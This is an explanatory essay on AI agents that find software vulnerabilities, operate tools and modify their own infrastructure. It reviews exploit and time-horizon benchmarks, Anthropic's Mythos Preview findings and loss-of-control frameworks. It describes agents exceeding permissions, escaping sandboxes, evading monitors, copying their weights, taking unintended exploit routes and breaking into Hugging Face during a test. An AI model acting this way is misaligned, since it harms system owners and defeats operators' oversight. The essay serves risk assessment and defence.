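# AI systems that find vulnerabilities, operate tools and modify their own infrastructure as a distinct risk

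## What kind of AI system is meant, and how does it differ from an assistant?

An AI assistant answers a person's request, and the person decides what to do with the answer. An AI agent works towards a goal over many steps, choosing each action itself after receiving the result of the previous one. If a programmer shows an assistant code with a security flaw, the assistant points out the flaw, and the programmer fixes it, reports it or leaves it alone. An agent that comes across the same flaw while working towards a goal can use it to get past a restriction, then change the machine it runs on so that it can keep working. No person makes these decisions, and the people in charge may learn of them only later, from the logs.

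That example combines three capabilities: finding security flaws in software, operating other software through external tools, and altering the computers and programs on which the agent itself runs. Researchers, developers and some officials claim that a system with all three that acts without a person approving each step poses a risk distinct from those of each capability alone. They also claim that it needs stronger controls than an AI that only assists a person.

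### The parts of an agent

Assistants and agents both start from a model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text and other data to produce more of the same kind. The phone feature that suggests the next word is a much smaller, distantly related program. A model's weights, the long list of numbers produced by training, hold what it has learned. They are stored as files, so anyone who copies them and has enough computers can run the model without the developer's permission.

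A model by itself only produces output. Developers turn it into an agent by adding a scaffold, which is ordinary software that gives the model its instructions, records what has happened so far and carries out the actions specified in its output. A tool is any outside program or service that the scaffold lets the model operate, such as a web browser, a calendar or a company's payment system. With a mail tool, for example, an agent can send an email that an assistant without tools could only draft.

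*From Thinker to Society* (Zhang, Zhou et al., 2026), a survey of agent security, divides an agent into perception, a reasoning core, memory and action. When someone asks an agent to move a dental appointment, for example, the scaffold gives the model the request and the contents of the calendar. The model outputs a plan, which a controller breaks into separate operations. The controller checks whether the agent has permission for each operation, and the calendar program makes the change only after that check. The result goes back to the model as new input and the cycle repeats, perhaps hundreds of times in a long task. With an assistant, a person does the checking instead of the controller.

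Removing the person changes the consequences of an error. Models sometimes produce fluent falsehoods, called hallucinations. When an assistant hallucinates, the result is a false sentence, which the reader may catch. Zhang and colleagues point out that the same error in an agent can lead to a damaged file system or an unauthorised payment, and they describe this as a shift from "thinking wrong" to "acting wrong". They add that actions that look harmless individually can do severe damage in combination. A check that examines each action separately may therefore approve every step of a harmful chain.

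The border between assistant and agent is gradual. A coding program that asks its user to approve every command is built as an agent but works much like an assistant. When the user switches the approvals off, the model and the scaffold stay the same, but the user now only sets the goal. According to the news site TechInformed, the International AI Safety Report 2026 makes a similar distinction for cyberattacks, between AI that assists with single steps and AI that executes the whole operation. The report concluded that AI systems could not reliably carry out long attack sequences without humans, but it was published in February 2026, before the incidents of the following summer.

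An AI agent can work without supervision and without being hostile. Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describe Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026 and that humans can only watch. Agents post there without direct human instruction and don't need to exploit a security flaw to do so.

### Flaws, and the places where agents run

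An agent's infrastructure is everything it needs to run: the scaffold, the host machines and networks, the accounts it logs in with, the stored weights, and the training pipeline that would produce its next version. Developers often confine an agent to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep the agent's actions from affecting anything outside it.

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in how it is configured, that lets someone do what the owner did not permit. An exploit is a working method of using that flaw. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the people who could fix it do not yet know about, so no patch exists.

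Koch (2026), in *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense*, discusses Copy Fail, a vulnerability in the core of the Linux operating system that shows how these terms fit together. It allowed a user with few privileges on a machine to gain full control of it. An outsider first needed access to the machine, for instance through a stolen password. Ubuntu, which distributes a version of Linux, published a stopgap and then directed users to the repaired software. The US government's catalogue of flaws already under attack listed 15 May 2026 as the deadline for fixing it. By then Copy Fail was not a zero-day, but every unpatched machine was still vulnerable to it. Koch concludes that a modest flaw can become critical if an attacker can easily combine it with another weakness, a property he calls "chainability".

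### The three capabilities and where the list came from

The literature first treated vulnerability discovery, tool operation and infrastructure modification separately. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) listed nine dangerous capabilities for which developers should test their models. The group included researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. One capability was cyber-offence, which covered discovering vulnerabilities, writing code to exploit them and making sound decisions once inside a network. Another was self-proliferation, which covered a model that breaks out of its local environment, pays for its own computing power or copies out its own weights. Long-horizon planning and the development of new AI systems were listed separately.

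The rows already overlapped. One way Shevlane and colleagues said a model could break out was by exploiting a vulnerability in the system it runs on, which is a form of cyber-offence. They wrote that the riskiest scenarios would combine several capabilities, and they left it to further research to find out which combinations would be worst. They also noted that the user or another AI system can sometimes supply a missing capability. Tool operation has no row of its own. They deliberately left out generally useful skills such as browsing the internet, although they acknowledged that such skills could matter.

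By 2026, single products had begun to fit several of the separate rows. Koch describes one kind of system, an agent that inspects code, calls tools and coordinates work over many steps. The tools he lists include security scanners, browsers, command lines and cloud services. An agent that can retry and adapt its plan between calls can do far more with these tools than a program that runs each of them once.

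Infrastructure modification ranges widely in severity, and the mild end is ordinary research. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes an experimental coding agent that its developers built to read and rewrite the code of its own scaffold, for example by adding a new tool, and then test whether the new version performs better. At the severe end, an agent would act without anyone's approval to alter the systems that monitor it or copy its own weights out of secure storage.

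### Ability, permission and tendency

How dangerous an AI system is depends on its permissions and tendencies as well as its abilities. Ability is what the system can do when someone asks for it and supplies what it needs. Permission covers which tools, accounts and networks the operators let it use, and whether a person must approve an action first. Tendency is how often the system does things nobody asked for. For example, a locksmith has the ability to open a neighbour's front door but no permission to do so, and ideally no tendency to do it anyway.

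"Tendency" here means how often a behavior occurs over many runs, and it implies nothing about whether the model has wishes or intentions. Access that an agent gains through an exploit does not count as permission, because no operator granted it.

The distinction between ability and tendency affects how to interpret evidence. When testers instruct an agent to break into a practice network and it succeeds, they learn about its ability but very little about whether it tends to do such things without being told to. A year without incidents is just as hard to interpret, because the system may have no tendency to exceed its bounds, or its operators may never have given it the access it would need to try.

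European regulators use the same division under other names. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), where GPAI stands for general-purpose AI, sorts the sources of risk into capabilities, propensities and affordances. The capabilities include, as separate entries, offensive cyber capabilities, the use of tools, and a model's capability to "modify its own implementation environment". The propensities include misalignment with human intent and lawlessness. The affordances include access to tools, the level of human oversight and weak infrastructure security. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) describes the code as a voluntary tool that 13 independent experts developed with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders.

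The code lists autonomy twice, once as the model's capability to operate autonomously and again, under human oversight, as the degree of autonomy that people allow it. Everyday talk of "autonomous AI" doesn't distinguish between them, though an operator can change the permitted degree of autonomy in an afternoon, while changing the capability requires changing the model or its scaffold.

*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides some experimental support for keeping the questions apart. It borrows from criminology the view that harmful conduct requires motive, capability and weak control at once. For AI systems, these become misaligned motive, harm-enabling capability and monitoring evasion, which the framework measures with 29 tasks and multiplies together. Because the scores are multiplied, high capability cannot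 make up for a very low score elsewhere. If each score ran from 0 to 1, a model with 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 would get 0.081, while a model with 0.5 on all three would get 0.125.

Huang and colleagues then ran 13 models through 400 simulated cases. A case counted as a failure only if the agent completed the harmful objective and a second AI model that audited the record afterwards missed it. Across the 13 models, the combined score and the average failure rate had a correlation of 0.84, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relation. For single models in single scenarios, the correlation was 0.57. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro performed similarly on capability, but GPT-5.2 failed much less often. Huang and colleagues attribute this gap to monitoring evasion.

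Thirteen models are a small sample. The researchers also built each scenario from the same traits that the score measures, so some agreement was expected. The comparison of the two models is still useful because it shows, in a controlled setting, that capability alone did not determine the outcome. The score does not include permission, because the designer of a simulation decides what access the agent has.

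Shevlane and colleagues proposed a more cautious rule in 2023. They would treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities were sufficient to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues goals its developers did not intend (misalignment). Under that rule, ability alone triggers strict controls. Evidence about how the model tends to behave is considered afterwards, when the developer has to show that it will behave as intended. The rule will place strict controls on some models that would never have caused trouble, but it avoids relying on early measurements of a model's tendencies, which may be misleading if the model behaves differently under test.

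### Misuse and loss of control

Such systems can cause harm in two ways. In misuse, a person directs the system to do the damage. The Congressional Research Service's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks* lists among known attacks an espionage operation involving Anthropic's Claude, which Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. In loss of control, the system acts outside what its operators authorised and they cannot readily stop it. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* similarly describes risks from humans losing the ability to reliably "direct, modify, or shut down a model". Huang and colleagues set a higher bar, requiring durable operation beyond effective human control and irreversible consequences.

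Under any of these definitions, many agent failures are not loss of control. An agent that deletes the wrong folder but stops on command has made an error. An agent that leaves its sandbox without being asked, and is shut down by engineers within minutes, has exceeded its permissions and given some evidence of how it tends to behave, but its operators could still stop it.

When a person misuses an agent, that person supplies the harmful aim, so the risk depends mostly on the agent's ability and access, and the tendency that matters is whether the model refuses. Loss of control requires no such person, and the model's tendency to take unrequested steps becomes central. To counter misuse, a developer can restrict who gets the system and what it will agree to do. For legitimate agents that overstep, Koch recommends human approval gates, narrower tools, audit records and a way to undo changes.

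Koch also describes a case between misuse and loss of control, in which attackers take over a company's own agent through its credentials, memory or tools. To the company this looks like loss of control, though a person is directing the harm. An episode can also change from one kind to the other. Someone who uses an agent to attack one firm's network commits misuse. If the agent then moves on to networks that nobody specified and its operator cannot call it back, the operator has also lost control of it.

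## What shows that an AI system can find vulnerabilities on its own?

The claim that an AI system "found a vulnerability" can refer to achievements of very different difficulty. The easiest is recognition. Suppose a program for viewing photos trusts the length stated in a picture file without checking it. Someone shows a model the twenty relevant lines of code, and the model points out the missing check. The model can evidently recognize this kind of flaw, but the test doesn't show whether it could have found those lines among half a million, or whether it would raise a false alarm over twenty sound ones.

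In reproduction, which is harder, the agent reads a description of the flaw and has to build a picture file that makes the program crash. A crash is difficult to fake, so success shows that the agent has traced a path through the code to the flaw, although somebody else found the flaw first. In discovery, the agent gets the program but no description. If it reports a flaw that the maintainers did not know about and can confirm, it has shown that it can search as well as analyse. The flaw may still be trivial, since many crashes only close the program.

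A working exploit shows that an attacker can use a flaw. In the example, the exploit would be a picture that makes the computer run the sender's commands. Testers often switch off the protections that modern systems use to contain such errors, which makes exploits much easier to write. The strongest evidence is therefore an exploit that works on current software with its usual protections on, and that an agent produces without human help after the first instruction. Even that exploit defeats only one program, and attacking an organisation takes many more steps, which researchers test separately on simulated networks.

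### CyberGym and the reproduction of known flaws

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, that mainly tests whether AI agents can reproduce known flaws. Each of its 1,507 tasks uses a real flaw that maintainers have since repaired in one of 188 open-source projects. The agent receives a description of the flaw, typically about two dozen words long, and the source code from just before the repair, typically several hundred thousand lines. It then has to write an input that triggers the flaw, and it can test and revise its attempts.

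To check an answer, the testers run the input on both the unrepaired and repaired versions of the program. Both versions contain a tool that halts the program when it misuses memory. The input counts only if it halts the old version but not the repaired one, which shows that the agent hit the described flaw and not a nearby one. The check is reliable, but it limits the benchmark to errors that such a tool can detect, mostly memory errors in C and C++ programs. This excludes serious flaws that don't cause a crash, such as one that lets a web shop's customer read another customer's invoices.

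When the benchmark appeared in June 2025, the best result was 11.9%, from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A later revision of the paper reported 17.9% for Claude Sonnet 4, and 22.0% for GPT-5, which reasoned at length before acting, on a subset of 300 tasks. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, Anthropic reported 83.1% for Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, with one attempt at each of the 1,507 tasks. Lushbinary's *GPT-5.5-Cyber vs Claude Mythos 5* (2026) gives 85.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber on 22 June 2026.

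Scores cannot rise much above that. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by the AI research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that about 5% of the descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw. Epoch suspects that the best models already score about as high as the tasks allow. *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, a post by the security vendor depthfirst, cautions that the difference between scores of 90% and 95% may reflect tuning to the benchmark more than a useful difference in skill.

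A high reproduction score is also weak evidence of discovery, because agents rely heavily on the description of the flaw. When Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the code without a description, it triggered the target flaw in 3.5% of tasks, compared with about 9% when it had the description. The 3.5% somewhat understates what the model could discover, since an agent that found a different flaw got no credit. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), a successor benchmark with 920 flaws from 139 projects, tests whether agents can find a flaw, prove it and repair it.

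### ExploitGym and the step to a working exploit

Finding a flaw and using it are different skills. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's main concern in testing Mythos Preview was its ability to turn flaws into components of an attack and combine them into a complete one.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can exploit 898 real flaws. 520 come from ordinary programs, 185 from the engine that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser, and 193 from the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system. The agent receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, so it does not need to find the flaw. Its task is to use the flaw to run code with privileges it should not have.

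Each target stores a new secret that the agent is not permitted to access, and the agent submits the secret as proof of success. A second AI agent reads the record of the run to check that the first one used the intended flaw and not an easier one. On 58 runs that human experts had labelled, one judge model matched the experts' labels on all 58 and another on 56.

In the first results, from May 2026, agents had two hours per task. The testers switched off both the standard protections in the target software and the developers' filters against misuse. Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 tasks (17.5%) and GPT-5.5 in 120 (13.4%). GPT-5.4 did so in 54, and the four other models in no more than 15 each.

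The agents obtained the secret more often than these figures show. Mythos Preview obtained it in 226 tasks, but in 69 of those it used a route other than the intended flaw. Agents that did this had usually come across a more useful flaw nearby. Less often, they judged the supplied flaw unusable and searched the program for another. The exploit test therefore produced some accidental evidence that agents can find flaws themselves, although some of these may have been old flaws that the model remembered.

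Scores have since risen quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reports a score of 42.4% for that model, and Radar Digital's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 48.5% on ExploitGym* (2026) reports 48.5% for a more specialised model launched in November. The highest possible score is well below 100%, because some of the flaws can't be exploited in this way. ExploitGym's creators told Epoch AI that an exploit is probably possible for 60–70% of the flaws. If the true share is 65%, GPT-6 Cyber solved about three quarters of the solvable tasks.

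Part of the rise since May comes from extra time. OpenAI ran Astra with no time limit, while the May figures allowed two hours. When Wang and colleagues let Mythos Preview work for up to six hours, it kept adding successes well past the second. (ExploitGym was also the test in progress when OpenAI agents broke into the company Hugging Face in July 2026, an incident that a later section describes.)

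### Mythos Preview and flaws nobody knew about

A model may remember the answers to a benchmark of old flaws, but it cannot remember a zero-day, because nobody has published it. The best-known claim of zero-day discovery dates from 7 April 2026, when Anthropic (2026) announced that Mythos Preview had found "thousands" of severe flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model that Anthropic at first released only to selected partners.

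*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company searched for vulnerabilities. Researchers placed a program and its source code in a container with no internet access and gave the model a short prompt asking it to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, ran the program to test its guesses, and wrote a report with a demonstration of the flaw. Many copies worked in parallel on different files, starting with those the model had ranked as most likely to contain flaws. A final copy filtered out reports that were technically valid but unimportant. People intervened in almost none of these searches after the first prompt. In one search, the model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw lets an outsider crash machines over a network.

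Professional human reviewers had checked only 198 of these "thousands" of findings. They agreed with the model's severity rating exactly in 89% of cases and to within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues estimated from this sample that there were over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more of high severity, if the agreement holds for the rest. It may not, because the sample was not random. Anthropic sends the most severe bugs to its reviewers first.

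Maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws by then, and Anthropic kept the details of the others private. It did publish digital fingerprints of some reports, which outsiders can later use to check that the reports existed in April and have not been changed since. The fingerprints don't show whether the reports are correct.

The comparison with Anthropic's earlier models is more informative because the company ran all of them on the same targets, once at each of roughly 7,000 entry points into open-source programs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each produced about 250 to 275 crashes in the two lowest grades of severity and one in the middle grade. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes in the two lowest grades and took complete control of ten fully patched targets.

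### Was Mythos Preview new at discovery?

Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June 2026 and found strong support for a jump in exploit development but weaker support for a jump in discovery. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of newly recorded severe flaws exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Anthropic had also offered its partners up to $100 million in usage credits, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them.

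AISLE, a startup, offers some evidence for that view. It claims that even some small open models, whose weights anyone can download, recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic showcased. This is the most basic level of ability, because someone else had already singled out the flaws. It shows that the largest models are not the only ones with the required knowledge, but not that a small model would have found the same flaws in a whole codebase.

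The other piece is curl, a widely used program for transferring data and one of the most heavily audited codebases in the world. Its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners on it. Mythos Preview then found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. Epoch concludes that AI systems were already very good at finding flaws and that Mythos Preview's advantages in this area are probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity. This sceptical reading is hardly reassuring, because it means that the ability to find flaws is older and more widely available than Anthropic's announcement suggested.

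In October 2026, Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues at Arizona State University reported a compatible result in *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*. Their agents used general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 to survey a target, choose which kinds of flaw to look for, propose specific candidates and try to confirm them. The group found around 200 distinct crashes in the Linux kernel, where automated testing had run continuously for a decade. More than 20 of the bugs had received numbers in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and the group was still reporting the rest.

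Windows drivers, the programs that let the operating system control devices, were harder because their makers rarely publish the source code. The agents did poorly on raw machine code, so the researchers first ran it through a tool that reconstructs something closer to source code. Most of the suspected flaws were still false alarms, and a person had to sort through them.

An agent examining firmware, the software built into a device, reported an encryption flaw in a Bluetooth product. It withdrew the claim after recorded radio traffic showed that the device never ran the code in question. An agent had asked the researchers to buy the equipment for recording this traffic and had suggested brands. People took part throughout, choosing targets, supplying tools and sometimes operating the hardware.

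### How a headline count shrinks

In the CyberGym experiments, Wang and colleagues asked agents to reproduce known flaws. Some of the agents' inputs also crashed the repaired programs, so they had hit something else. There were 759 such crashes, but only 35 of the inputs still crashed the latest version of their program. After the researchers traced the causes by hand and merged duplicates, nine previously unreported flaws remained. The other crashes were real, but counting all 759 as new vulnerabilities would have overstated the total by a factor of more than 80.

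A larger share of crashes turned out to be new flaws when agents searched the current versions of 431 projects directly. GPT-5 caused 56 crashes, which revealed 22 new flaws, and GPT-4.1 caused 16, which revealed 7. Both models found four of the same flaws. Overall, the research found 34 zero-days, and maintainers had fixed ten of them when the paper was written.

A crash at least proves that something went wrong, but reports about web applications have no such built-in check, and false positives are the main problem. Bajaj and colleagues received more than 200 reports on about 25 applications, each with a demonstration that an agent had tried on a local copy. A second set of agents halved the number by keeping only flaws that a remote attacker could exploit, but the researchers still found many false positives among the rest. In one, a process exposed passwords, but only to developers who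 already had access. In another, an agent reported that one user could see another's data, which the application was designed to allow.

Neither team's count measures how many of the confirmed flaws an attacker could use, or how much damage that would cause. For example, Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video program used by many large services, but Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to exploit. The same questions apply to newer claims. According to Radar Digital, OpenAI credits GPT-6 Cyber with identifying 81 severe flaws in the Firefox browser and developing 948 exploits on Linux. The Linux exploits may involve fewer than 948 flaws, because several exploits can use the same one.

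### Test conditions that raise the score

Most of these results depend on access to source code. BB Arena, a commercial benchmark, gives agents neither code nor hints and requires them to prove four successive stages of an attack on a web application or service. Claude Opus 5, the best model on BB Arena's (2026) published list, had solved 22 of 100 tasks as of 25 November 2026. The comparison is imperfect because web flaws differ from memory errors and the benchmark's operator also sells training tasks to AI developers. Newer models may also be less hindered by missing source code. OpenAI reports that Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in a test that required working out a program's logic from its machine code.

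It is harder to rule out that models are remembering published answers. Wang and colleagues compared four models on flaws disclosed before and after each model's training data ended and found no significant difference, although the later groups contained only 88 to 142 flaws. In a newer comparison, scores were much lower on recent flaws. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark of 41 older flaws in Chrome's engine, but 39.0% on 20 flaws from June to August 2026. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 78.5% to 5.5%, or to 11.5% when fewer runs hit a limit on their number of steps. Memory may account for part of the fall, but the newer test also included official releases of Chrome, and some of its flaws may permit no full exploit.

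A score can also reflect human help. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits* (2026) reports that Mythos reached the highest stage on 21 of ExploitBench's 41 flaws with occasional nudges from a person. David Brumley, who presented the results, warned against assuming they would apply to web applications.

Developers usually disable their own safeguards for these tests, which is reasonable if the aim is to measure ability. Ordinary customers can do much less with the models. When Wang and colleagues switched OpenAI's default filters back on, the filters stopped GPT-5.5 before its first action in 88.2% of cases, and the model made no progress towards an exploit in the rest. The public version of Astra refuses requests for exploits, and OpenAI restricts GPT-6 Cyber to authorised security researchers (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Unveils GPT-6 Cyber*).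 The higher scores from tests without safeguards show what approved testers can get from a model, and probably what someone who stole the weights could get too.

### What a finding costs

A published success may also be one of many attempts. The run that found the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50, but nobody knew beforehand which run would succeed. Carlini and colleagues report that the full search took about a thousand runs, cost just under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. If "several dozen" means about 40, each finding cost roughly $500. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost about $10,000.

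Exploits cost a similar amount. In ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 cost an estimated $34.55 per task on average, or about $31,000 for all 898 tasks. It succeeded on 120 of them with the target's protections off, so each working exploit cost about $260. El lado del mal's *ExploitBench* (2026) gives an average of $204 per exploit for Mythos on ExploitBench.

These figures don't include the people who check the results. Anthropic pays contractors to validate reports before it sends them to maintainers, and it limits how many it sends so that the maintainers can keep up. An attacker has no duty to do either and needs only one report to be correct.

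### Exploits against defended software

Standard protections still stop most of the exploits that agents write. When Wang and colleagues repeated the successful ExploitGym tasks with the protections turned on, Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's fell from 120 to 21. The other five models had three successes in total.

Bajaj and colleagues at Arizona State met the same obstacle with a Linux kernel flaw that had been in the code for more than four years. Their agent spent two days trying to get past one of the kernel's defences and failed. A human expert then supplied the missing idea and helped choose the methods, and the agent finished an exploit that won a $10,000 bounty from Google. The group concludes that complex flaws in a hardened kernel still need human expertise at critical steps. However, they used Claude Opus 4.6, which lost all its successes in ExploitGym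 when the protections were turned on.

Stronger models have since gone further. The security company Irregular built a benchmark, FrontierCyber, to test the highest level of capability directly. According to Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* (2026), the agent receives a goal and a starting point on a real phone, database or network with its normal defences on. Irregular plants no flaws and gives no hints about where to look. Human experts and automatic checks assess how far the agent got, with partial credit for finding a genuine flaw.

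Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model found a previously unknown flaw in the then-latest release of a widely deployed open-source database system and wrote an exploit that ran code with the database server's privileges. OpenAI, which rates Astra at its Critical level for cybersecurity, says expert-led tests produced similar results against hardened browsers and operating systems. Irregular has withheld the technical details because some of the flaws may still be present in systems in use, so outsiders cannot yet check how much the model did alone or how many attempts it needed.

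## What shows that it can carry out long tasks through external tools?

Most jobs on a computer, including an attack on an organisation, consist of many actions that depend on one another. An agent works through them in a loop, choosing one tool call at a time and revising its plan after each result. Suppose an agent has to find out why a company's nightly backup keeps failing. An error in the log suggests that the backup program is broken. Before reinstalling the program, the agent runs a command to check the free disk space. The disk is full, so the agent looks for files to delete instead.

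The scaffold keeps a record of earlier calls and results, so the agent can build on what it learned an hour ago, but its mistakes stay in the record too. If it misreads a log at the start, it may spend the rest of the task repairing the wrong program. METR is a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do without human help. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observed that agents often seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills for single steps.

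### What a tool lets an agent reach

A shell is a program that runs typed commands on a computer. An agent with shell access can read files, install software, and write and run new programs. It can do anything the shell's user account is allowed to do on that machine, and can contact any other machine it can reach over the network.

A browser lets an agent reach much more of the internet but usually do less at each site, because websites offer visitors only certain functions. For example, someone who can search a library's catalogue normally can't change it. A browser also exposes the agent to text written by strangers, some of which may be instructions meant to divert it from its task.

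Account credentials, such as passwords and access keys, extend what an agent's other tools can reach. An agent with only a browser can read a bank's home page, but if it also has a customer's password, it can move the customer's money, and the bank's records will show an ordinary login. Credentials can also work on machines far outside the agent's sandbox. To know what an agent can affect, an operator therefore has to consider its accounts as well as its tools.

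### How METR derives a time horizon

METR measures how well agents carry out long tasks through external tools by comparing them with people, using a method described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays skilled professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks, it estimates the time instead. An agent then attempts each task six times, and reviewers check the runs for reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way the designers did not intend.

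For each agent, METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the time a person needs. In simple form, the curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b)

where t is the human time, H is the agent's 50% time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the predicted chance is one half. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve predicts success four times in five. If H is two hours and b is 1, for example, the 80% horizon is 30 minutes, and the chance of completing an eight-hour task is 20%.

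The required success rate depends on the consequences of failure. An attacker who can easily try again may be content with 50%, while a hospital that lets an agent change patient records would need far more than 80%. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so the chance of success on a particular two-hour task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people who are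 new to the project, so an employee who already knew the code would often be faster.

### Why the measure runs out at 16 hours

On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its chart of 50% time horizons, the task lengths at which models succeed half the time. It warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Estimating a model's horizon requires tasks both shorter and longer than it, including plenty that the model fails. When a model succeeds at nearly everything, its horizon lies beyond the longest tasks, and the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve relating success to task length. In March, METR (2026) had reported that its results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis. Correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% but changed those of earlier models less.

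On 20 November, METR published new measurements in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and tasks that require judgement. Some abilities continued to grow exponentially, but the models were weaker on judgement than on coding. In one task, the models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

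Outside analysts are more confident in the trend in METR's time horizons than in the individual values. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous analyst, recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were all too high or all too low by as much as people differ from one another. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%.

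Equal proportional increases in the time horizon may not represent equal progress, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without METR's assumption of a steady relation between difficulty for AI and the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI systems, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

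### Ordinary work on a computer

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs because they have clear instructions and a program can check the answer. Results from real work are lower. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), published by the Russian technology site iXBT, reports OpenAI's figures for its own research staff. OpenAI's coding agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

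Although these agents were more than a year newer than GPT-5, they failed at more than half of the tasks in the range where METR had placed GPT-5's 50% horizon. The comparison isn't exact because, as OpenAI warns, employees may change which tasks they hand over as models improve. Success rates also varied widely by type of work, with 79% for monitoring a model's training and only 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models.

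Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks exaggerate what agents can do. He reports that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. He thinks this is partly because benchmark designers favour tasks that a machine can mark. METR itself also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when graders judged the work as a whole.

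Epoch AI tested six models on work from its own office. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its general index of AI capabilities. A model could get most of a task right and still fall short of such a standard. It could still be useful, but someone would have to find and fix the remaining faults.

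### The 32-step network attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures how well they carry out long cybersecurity tasks. Some of its tests cover single skills. AISI found that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level ones, which no model could complete before April 2025. An attack on an organisation also requires an agent to combine such skills across many machines. To test this, AISI builds cyber ranges, simulated networks for practising attacks.

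The Last Ones is a cyber range that simulates a small company's network. Attacking it takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control. People would need around 20 hours to complete them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. The AI agent starts with access to the network and faces no defenders. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

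It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, or 69% with partial credit, and completed all 32 in 30% of attempts. The seven unfinished attempts must have averaged about 18 steps. How much a partial attack matters depends on where it stops, since an intruder may be able to steal something valuable halfway through.

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model had finished the first range in 6 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, chance could explain the difference. But the newer version also solved a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had solved that range before.

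### Why small gains per step matter

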